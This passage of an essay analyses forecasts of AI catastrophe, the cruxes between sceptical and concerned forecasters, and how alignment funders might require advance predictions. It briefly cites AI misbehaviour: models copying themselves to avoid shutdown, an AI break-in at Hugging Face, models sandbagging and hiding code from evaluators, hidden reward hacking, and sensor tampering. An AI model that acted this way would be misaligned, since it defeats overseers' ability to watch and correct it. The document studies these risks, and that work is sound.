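Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will go up to 28%, and if not, she will go down to 15.7%. For her, the question is worth:

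0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 ≈ 0.0045

A perfect question, whose answer would settle whether the catastrophe will happen, would have a value of 0.217 for her. This one is about 2% as informative, similar to the questions that ranked highly for the concerned group. Each participant's best question did somewhat better, with a median value of about 5% of the maximum in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics.

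Value of discrimination (VOD) is for two people. It measures how much less they should expect to disagree once they know the answer. Their disagreement D is the divergence in both directions added together, and m is a compromise between their estimates of how likely a yes is:

D = KL(p, q) + KL(q, p)

VOD = D now − (m × D if yes + (1 − m) × D if no)

The best question by this measure was whether evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned (both names are aliases), were the median pair out of 121 on this question. Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael at 31.5%, which makes m about 22%.

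| | Now | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael's estimate of catastrophe | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Disagreement (D) | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

The expected disagreement afterwards is about 0.466, 5% less than now. In percentage points, the gap should shrink from 22.7 to about 21.7.

A yes would widen the gap between Blake's and Yael's beliefs. A no is more likely and would narrow the gap by making Yael less worried, but whether the gap shrinks on average depends on whose probabilities you use. Using Yael's, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because nobody can expect an answer to move their own belief in a known direction. Using Blake's, it falls to 20.9, because Blake gives a no a higher probability than Yael does.

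This helps to explain why Rosenberg and colleagues warn that no single question is likely to remove much of a large disagreement. If such a question existed, they argue, people "would already disagree less". Suppose both groups agreed that a yes to some question would mean a 25% chance of catastrophe and a no would mean none. For the concerned group to put the overall chance of catastrophe at 20% and the sceptics to put it at 0.12%, the concerned group would have to give a yes an 80% chance and the sceptics about 0.5%. People can disagree that much about the next few years, so the warning has exceptions. But two well-informed groups that have talked for eight weeks will rarely disagree that much about the answer while agreeing completely about what it would mean.

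### Why different questions moved the two groups

The groups disagreed about how likely many events were, and also about what the events would mean. These are the median answers for some of the questions that would resolve by 2030:

| Question | Chance of a yes (sceptics / concerned) | Risk of catastrophe after a yes (sceptics / concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the dangerous abilities | 1% / 25% | 1% / 25% |
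| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% / 30% | 1% / 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% / 20% | 0.10% / 6% |
| Experts accept a solution to alignment in principle | 5% / 5% | 0.10% / 2% |
| Superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 20% / 40% | 0.75% / 25% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 20% / 10% | 0.12% / 20% |

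Many sceptics thought that killing everyone would be very difficult, so progress in lethal technology mattered to them. They also doubted that AI would seek power by default, and would have become more worried if an AI had influenced an election by itself. The concerned group already expected AI to be dangerous unless somebody solved alignment, so it cared most about signs of a solution. Both groups put the chance of an accepted solution at 5%. Such a solution would have lowered the concerned group's estimate of the risk to 2% and left the sceptics' estimate unchanged.

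The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of the five alignment researchers (Christiano, Soares, Nanda, Ngo and Shah) halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant would be much less worried, but the median sceptic's view would not change at all. One sceptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they weren't convincing now, a change in their views might not be either.

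Questions like these are a poor substitute for advance predictions about AI, because a forecaster can predict that a trusted person will be convinced without naming the evidence that will convince them. Someone would still have to ask Ngo or Shah what would make them halve their estimates.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that some seemingly relevant questions had no value for the median person in either group. One was whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing convergent instrumental subgoals, meaning aims such as staying switched on that help with almost any other goal. The median concerned participant thought this 65% likely. One participant said it would not be very difficult to demonstrate, and another said the answer depended entirely on who was judging. Both groups considered the underlying idea important, so the problem was probably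 the question's wording. An early sign that is too easy to produce has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even if the threat model behind it is correct.

The evaluator question avoided this problem, but concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer. Others would have become less worried, because they thought it would mean that evaluators were working well enough to catch the danger.

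People may also be bad at predicting what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to have little effect on their risk estimates, yet a few lowered their estimates substantially during the project because of attention from policymakers. Another question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second bigger than the first. When participants spent ten minutes on the question, the median concerned participant put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened, compared with 17% when they spent an hour. So besides asking researchers what would change their minds, somebody should check whether it did once the result is in.

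With only 11 people in each group, many of the rankings could be due to chance. The researchers tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 from the same participants. The concerned group's top few questions usually stayed near the top, but chance largely determined the order of most of the sceptics' questions.

### What has happened to the cruxes since

As of early December 2026, no evaluator appears to have concluded that models have all three dangerous abilities, so the question seems to be open, with four years left. It may be hard to judge even then. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong pointed out that the condition about avoiding deactivation is ambiguous, and that on one reading a model built for specialised hardware would have to do work that would take a team of human engineers.

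The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI models came closer to settling a different question, whether a developer would disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power. The question lists autonomous hacking as power-seeking behaviour, so the break-in should count. But the answer is yes only if the developer also disabled, permanently shut down or destroyed the system in response.

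One question does appear to have a clear answer. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the remaining problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations meets that description. The sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did. By their own median forecasts, the concerned participants should now be at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, the same as at the end of the project. Nobody wrote a detailed rationale for this question, so it is unclear why AI solving such a problem should have reassured anyone.

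The institute does not seem to have asked the participants since 2023 whether they have changed their minds. It could ask them now, at least about mathematics, instead of waiting for 2030, to see whether they have made the updates they promised.

### The record of the 2022 tournament

The sceptics and the concerned group also differed in what they counted as good evidence. The sceptics tended to reason from how slowly the world usually changes, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought history was a poor guide to something so new, and noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others.

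One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory, because precedent is against them. Another replied that a complicated argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade smart people with good predictive records. That reply is convincing only if a good record on other subjects carries over to AI.

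The Forecasting Research Institute had some evidence on this from a larger project, its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, because forecasters wait a long time to learn whether they were right and it is hard to find short-term questions that stand in for the long-term ones. The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scored the first 38 questions to resolve.

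Participants had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

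The four results are not independent, because language models that improve quickly will tend to do better on all four. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by nearly 4 to 1, which is still meaningful. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

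The institute then checked whether people whose short-term forecasts had been more accurate gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so neither pessimists nor optimists can cite the overall accuracy scores as support for their view.

This is weak evidence that no connection exists. The 38 questions also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology, and the institute's account names only four AI benchmarks and does not list alignment as a subject. The scores would not show whether a participant had an excellent or a terrible theory of how training shapes a model's motives.

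The scores also measured skill imprecisely. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. That rule does well on such questions until something changes a great deal, so such questions are a particularly poor test of people who disagree about whether AI will break with the past.

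### Whether accuracy about capabilities earns trust about danger

The superforecasters were further off than the experts on AI progress. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts had expected it in 2030. Across the four AI results, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

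This is some evidence that superforecasters' general skill does not keep them from underestimating AI. It also weakens the reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, since the people who found the arguments for danger unconvincing mostly belonged to a group that has forecast AI progress poorly. But this doesn't show that those arguments are right, because anyone who always guesses high will score well in a period when AI keeps beating expectations.

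Whether a record on capabilities should count depends on how someone arrives at an estimate of danger. If an existential catastrophe from AI requires powerful AI, the estimate has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe given powerful AI)

The institute defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of cognitive work. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant 88%. The second part of the formula is then about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, though the medians may come from different people, so these figures are approximate. Telling the sceptics that powerful AI was certain would raise their estimate from 0.12% to 0.13%.

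Speed still matters, because several sceptics thought that 2100 was too soon. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans in 2450 as the main force shaping the future, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics gave these a 7.6% chance before 2100 and a further 12% in the following century. Over a thousand years, the two groups were fairly close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned participants.

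If events are moving a century faster than the sceptics thought, and nothing else in their view changes, their estimate of the chance of one of these outcomes before 2100 should rise from about 8% to about 20%. Sceptics who relied on slow progress should therefore be considerably more worried after the results of 2025 and 2026, while those who relied on the difficulty of killing everyone have much less reason to change their view.

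The record on capabilities is even less useful for settling disagreements between people who both expect very powerful AI, such as Barnett and Yudkowsky. A perfect forecast of next year's mathematics scores would not help anyone decide which of them to believe. Forecasters would need a record on the mechanisms behind the danger, such as how often models side with their graders or how much misbehaviour remains after safety training.

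The institute could add questions of this kind to its next tournament and score them separately from those about capabilities. More of the original questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far people should trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 turn out to be mostly right. A single score could be misleading, because the concerned group might be right about what AI can do by 2030 but greatly overestimate how often it deceives people. The group's overall accuracy might then look excellent even though its forecasts about danger had failed.

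## How the requirement changes which research gets done

Unlike entrants in a forecasting tournament, researchers choose their own questions, so a rule about predictions can change what they study. Suppose a funder renews grants only for people whose predictions about next year's models come true. A researcher worried about reward-seeking could spend the year measuring how often new models side with their graders. She could instead study what a reward-seeking AI would do once nobody could switch it off, which she can't observe in any current model. She may think the second question matters more, but she would lose the grant by working on it.

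Even if she picks the question she can measure, she has a reason to be timid. "At least a third of cases" might turn out wrong, so she predicts "more than 1%". The funder could ask for probabilities instead and score them with the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts:

penalty = (probability − result)²

The Brier score penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who honestly gives an event probability p should expect a penalty of p × (1 − p). That is about 0.05 for a prediction she thinks 95% likely and 0.25 for one she thinks 50% likely. She can lower her expected penalty by reporting her probabilities honestly, but also by choosing easy questions.

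The requirement can change the mix of research even if no researcher is timid or switches topic, and even if the funder never decides that superhuman AI is unimportant. Suppose 50 researchers work on questions that current models can answer, and 50 work on problems specific to superhuman AI. At each review, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second have made a successful prediction, and the funder drops everyone else. After two reviews, 32 people remain in the first group and two in the second.

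### Searching where the light is

John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), argues that a similar process has already shaped the field without any rule about predictions. He compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. He uses imaginary newcomers to explain why researchers do this.

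Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. She correctly realises that she is making no progress and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides in front of a judge. He produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth doesn't think Bob has made progress on anything likely to decide whether humanity survives, but such progress is hard to measure, unlike Bob's output.

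Carol starts on the same problem as Alice. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to watch it, and briefly wonders how to manage without trusting them. She sees no way to begin, so she turns to something easier and justifies the choice afterwards, for example by saying that future AIs will handle the hard part.

Wentworth offers no data on how many Bobs and Carols there are, and says he is mostly taking it for granted that the field looks in the wrong place. His account of Carol is hard to refute because he expects anyone who loses one justification to find another. He could test it by asking newcomers to write down which problem they think matters most, then checking a year later what they are working on. If Carol's story is typical, many will have moved to easier problems without finding new evidence that those problems matter more.

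One reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible prioritisation, since there is little point in working on a problem that nobody can make progress on. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems in his story about Alice and Bob might also be the right ones to work on.

A prediction rule would reinforce the bias he describes by giving Alice even less reason to stay, but it would also put pressure on weak work with current models. At present, Bob needs only tangible results. If he had to predict that debate would help judges more than some simpler method, he might be wrong, much as sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at Google DeepMind.

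### Work that nothing can correct

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who joined OpenAI for a year to work on AI safety, was more worried about research that is never tested. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), he said that progress in any science requires either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory. For years he thought AI alignment had neither, so researchers had no way to discover their mistakes. He saw a severe risk of "cult-like dynamics", in which influential leaders determine which problems count as important.

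Aaronson changed his mind about the prospects of alignment research when systems such as GPT-3 gave researchers something to experiment on. In his blog post *Reform AI Alignment* (2022), he contrasted an "Orthodox" branch led by Yudkowsky and MIRI with a "Reform" branch that he supports. Reform researchers see work on existing systems as one of the only ways to learn which safety ideas are promising.

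Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments that people do have a terrible record of solving problems without feedback, and that this is a central reason for the Orthodox branch's pessimism. He asked how studying the failures of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, would show which methods could align an AI that might be deceiving its developers. That was a fair question about DALL-E, but it is a weaker objection now that researchers can study models that hide code from evaluators or submit worse answers to avoid suspicion.

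Another commenter gave a reason to work on current systems that doesn't depend on how much researchers can learn from them about later ones. If safety techniques become standard practice across the industry now, developers will already be using them when more dangerous systems arrive.

Aaronson's worry applies especially to Wentworth's proposed remedy, which is to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc into a community mostly separate from the current field. He says such people tend to immediately see ways to approach the hard problems. Alice shows that people can sometimes tell without an experiment that they are stuck. But a group of very able people who all feel that they are making progress could be wrong for years, and keeping them apart from sceptics would make the error harder to notice. Wentworth's recruits would need some other check, most obviously mathematics.

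### Which agendas the rule fits

In a 2025 essay on using AI to automate alignment research, Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" work, people check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. In "conceptual research", they can only think and argue, because they have no experiments or formal proofs to rely on.

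A prediction rule is easiest to apply when there is a score, but a correct prediction about a score can mean very little. In one experiment that Carlsmith cites, training a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its reward-hacking without removing it. A researcher who had predicted that visible bad intentions would become rarer would have been right, even though her method made the reward-hacking harder to find.

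Normal science suits the rule much better, and it can sometimes address questions about superhuman AI indirectly. Another of Carlsmith's examples is an experiment on whether a weak supervisor can draw out the abilities of a stronger model, as people would have to do with a superhuman one. Suppose the supervisor, itself a small model, answers 60% of questions correctly. A larger model scores 90% when it learns from correct answers and 75% when it learns from the supervisor's flawed ones. It has recovered half of the difference:

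(75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 50%

A researcher could predict how this share will change as the larger model improves and the supervisor stays the same. A steady fall would be a bad sign for human supervision of superhuman AI.

The requirement fits conceptual research badly. Carlsmith uses that term for research that can't be checked, such as clarifying threat models, building a theory of agency and criticising safety plans that nobody can try yet. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it because physicists could test it.

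Research that cannot yet make near-term predictions can become testable later. Carlsmith points out that people discussed deceptive AI and ways of supervising very capable systems largely in theory before models were good enough for experiments. A strict rule in those years might have cut off ideas that researchers now test. This is a serious argument against applying the rule to everyone, though early ideas that became testable are easier to remember than those that never did.

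How much harm a strict rule would do therefore depends on how much conceptual work is still necessary. Carlsmith assumes that building a safe superintelligence will require a lot of it. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build AIs that do alignment research as well as the best human experts without major conceptual advances, and that those AIs could then help with the rest. He also asks how much untestable research people needed to learn to build rockets or nuclear reactors. However, engineers could test small rockets before they built large ones, and people disagree about whether small tests are informative enough for AI.

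### Theorems, counterexamples and milestones

Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because people are good at checking it, and Aaronson accepts it as a substitute for experiments. He cites his own field, where researchers have proved theorems about large quantum computers that nobody has built. But those researchers began with quantum mechanics, which physicists had tested thoroughly. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory of superhuman AI, so they can prove a theorem about an idealised agent without knowing whether the theorem applies to anything that developers will build.

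Researchers pursuing a mathematical agenda could commit in advance to a statement they expect to prove and the assumptions they will allow themselves. Otherwise, a researcher who gets stuck can keep adding assumptions until the theorem becomes easy. They should also explain what the theorem would let a developer do. Proofs alone are becoming a weaker sign of progress now that AI can solve long-stalled mathematical problems cheaply, while choosing a statement worth proving is still difficult.

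A researcher could also invite counterexamples. If she conjectures that every agent trained in a certain way will accept being switched off, one agent trained that way that resists would refute it. She might still save the agenda by narrowing the conjecture, but everyone would see what she no longer claimed.

A milestone can connect mathematical research to real networks. Paul Christiano's work on "heuristic arguments" seeks to explain a network's behaviour mathematically. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is sceptical of it because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments rather than sophisticated theory. A test on a small network could address this objection. Suppose the network gives a harmful output once in every million runs. Someone who runs it 10,000 times has a 99% chance of never seeing that output. Researchers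 could try to estimate the rate mathematically from the network's structure, using no more computing power than those 10,000 runs, and then check the estimate by running the network a billion times. Failure would be a good reason to doubt that the method works on a superhuman AI, though success would not prove that it does.

### What happened when journals accepted studies in advance

Psychologists have tried two versions of a prediction rule. In preregistration, researchers record their hypotheses and methods before they collect data. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, registered reports add a review of this plan before any data exist. If the reviewers approve it, the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the results. The researchers can then make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's permission, but they may add further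 analyses if they label them as exploratory. The journal *Cortex* launched registered reports in 2013, and more than 300 journals have since adopted them.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared how often the first hypothesis succeeded in 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered studies, none of them registered reports, with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. *Registered reports* examined an early version of the format in parapsychology, where it was used for tests of powers such as telepathy.

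| Comparison | Positive results with advance plans | Positive results without them |
|---|---|---|
| Registered reports in psychology | 44% | 96% |
| Registered reports in parapsychology | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| Preregistration alone in psychology | 69% | 68% |

If telepathy doesn't exist, about 5% of parapsychology tests should still succeed by chance at the usual statistical threshold. The registered reports came close to that rate, but the ordinary papers did not.

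Writing down a prediction seems to have made much less difference than knowing that the journal would publish the result even if the prediction failed. The comparison is imperfect, because van den Akker and colleagues counted many results in each paper while Scheel and colleagues counted only the first hypothesis, and psychologists may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt. Preregistered studies did tend to be more careful, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116. If the pattern is real, it counts against any version of the requirement that punishes researchers for failed predictions. A researcher whose grant depends on being right has a motive to look for an analysis that confirms her prediction, and a registered report removes most of that motive.

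The requirement doesn't seem to make research duller either. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

These ratings cover only completed studies, so we can't tell from them whether psychologists avoided questions that didn't fit the format, which is the main worry for alignment research. Timing would also be a problem for alignment researchers, since a developer might replace a model while reviewers were still discussing the plan for studying it. A funder could save time by combining the funding and publication decisions. *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* reports trials in which researchers applied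 for a grant and for a journal's acceptance at the same time.

### What happened when funders tolerated failure

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave him the grant but strongly recommended that he drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it, had good evidence that the method worked within four years, and in 2007 shared a Nobel Prize for it. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended if he had failed to get that evidence in time.

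Capecchi's project would have satisfied a demand for a risky prediction, since he expected a result that the experts thought nearly impossible. The project was in danger because of what would have happened if he had been wrong. His success does not show that the reviewers gave bad advice, because we rarely hear about the scientists who ignored such advice and failed.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; journal version 2011) compared two kinds of research funding. A typical NIH grant lasted three years, paid for a project with defined deliverables and was hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funded people instead of projects. It usually appointed them for five years, let them change direction, and gave them two more years of funding if it decided to drop them.

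The economists compared 73 biologists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who relied mainly on funders such as the NIH. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI group, then compared how each group's output changed. HHMI's biologists published 39% more papers than expected, and about 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. This suggests that they were taking bigger risks, because better scientists doing the same kind of work should have had fewer failures.

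HHMI tolerated failure only for a limited time. It dropped about 16% of its biologists at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second. Achievements during the preceding term clearly improved a biologist's chances of being kept only at the second review. Lakatos never said when leniency towards young programmes should end, but HHMI ended it roughly after the first term.

The study can't show that tolerance of failure caused the whole difference. HHMI chose its biologists partly for their promise, gave them more money and offered them better advice. Per dollar, they did not publish more papers than scientists with NIH funding. They were already among the best in their field, so the same freedom might do less for an average researcher.

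Applying the result to alignment raises two more problems. The HHMI group began to pull ahead only four or five years after appointment, which may be too slow if superhuman AI is close. Citations are also a better guide to quality in biology, where other laboratories can find out whether a technique works, than in research on systems that don't exist. If Wentworth is right about the field, the most cited alignment papers may be those that address easier problems instead of the central ones.

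### What alignment funders ask for now

No large alignment funder or AI laboratory appears to have announced that it requires advance predictions. Some may privately ask applicants what they expect to find, but their public terms mostly cover other things.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a funding round called the Alignment Project, with grants of up to £1 million. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), shortlisted applicants had four weeks to work on a full proposal with a research sponsor, and successful ones would receive monthly payments in arrears if they submitted their milestones. AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

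Unlike a prediction, a milestone such as "train 36 copies of the model by March" describes what the researcher will do, and she can meet it whatever the copies turn out to be like. She doesn't have to find a particular result, but meeting the milestone doesn't test her theory. Monthly payment against milestones also resembles the NIH's terms more than HHMI's.

In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked for a 300-word expression of interest by April 2025 and invited strong applicants to write a full proposal. Its guidance gives eligibility criteria for each research area and discusses the threat models that applicants' work might address. The funder could ask for predictions by adding one question to that guidance about what the applicant's chosen threat model implies for the next generation of models.

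Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, offered grants in 2026 that could reach $5 million or more for projects lasting one to three years. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* called for research on the "understanding, prediction, and control" of risks from frontier AI. Prediction here is a research topic, and an applicant could presumably study it without making a forecast of her own.

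Some of the selection effect therefore probably exists already. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a placement with the funder through a training programme for alignment researchers, includes assessing possible grants by importance, neglectedness and tractability in the work. The tractability criterion counts against problems that nobody knows how to start on. Carlsmith uses the 2025 call and a list of research directions from Anthropic to illustrate the experimental side of alignment research. Much of the funding already leans towards the kind of research that a prediction rule would encourage.

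### Ways to write the rule and ways to game it

A funder that still wanted predictions could ask for them about the premises of a threat model instead of its outcome. For example, researchers can check within a year whether reinforcement learning makes models pay more attention to their graders, but not whether a superhuman reward-seeker would seize control. This would let people who work on superhuman AI meet the requirement, though they could game it by testing a premise that nobody doubts.

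Suppose an argument needs five independent premises, four of them 95% likely and one 30% likely. The chance that all five are true is:

0.95⁴ × 0.30 ≈ 24%

Confirming one of the safe premises raises this probability to only 26%, while confirming the doubtful one raises it to 81%. The funder should therefore let critics choose which premise to test.

Conditional predictions suit researchers who think current models are too weak to show the danger. One might predict that once models can work alone for a month, they will side with the grader in at least half of cases. A researcher can easily cheat by choosing a condition that never clearly arrives, such as models becoming "highly agentic". A funder can prevent this by requiring a measurable condition and a date by which the researcher expects models to meet it. If models haven't met it by then, her main prediction is still untested, but she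 was wrong about how fast AI would progress.

A gentler rule would let a researcher omit the prediction if she recorded why. She might believe, for example, that a capable AI would hide its aims, or that the danger will come from a design nobody has built. Honest researchers could comply with very little effort and remain eligible. But applicants would soon learn which reasons funders accept, and many would paste in the same paragraph. The reason is more useful if it comes with a condition under which it expires, such as models gaining a named ability they still lack.

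Scoring researchers against their rivals deals with the problem of easy questions, because a researcher gains only by disagreeing with a rival and being right. If both give an event a 95% chance, they receive the same Brier penalty and neither gains. If she says 90% and her rival says 20%, her penalty is 0.01 and the rival's is 0.64 when the event happens. When it doesn't, hers is 0.81 and the rival's is 0.04.

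A researcher might look for a badly informed opponent, or two friends might take turns defending the foolish side so that each can list a win in an application. Funders could prevent both by choosing the opponents themselves. They would also need to stop critics from inventing predictions that a theory doesn't imply, which Mechanize arguably did with Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Some rivals will find nothing to bet on because they make the same predictions about the next few models, and they shouldn't lose funding for admitting it.

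These rules would do little for research that has no testable premises yet. To support it, a funder could set aside part of its budget, perhaps a fifth, for conceptual projects that compete only with one another. In the example of the 100 researchers, this could keep 20 people on problems specific to superhuman AI instead of two. People with weak experimental projects could abuse this by relabeling them as conceptual. Aaronson described a more serious risk, that a few influential people will decide what counts as good work and fund those who agree with them.

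Outside reviewers would help, and HHMI barred its own investigators from judging one another's renewals. Carlsmith observes that analytic philosophers often agree about which arguments are good even when they disagree about the conclusions, so reviewers may be able to recognise careful conceptual work without knowing whether it is right. Funders could check the reviewers by adapting an experiment he suggests, in which they would plant subtle mistakes in some arguments and see how many the reviewers caught, with and without help from AI.
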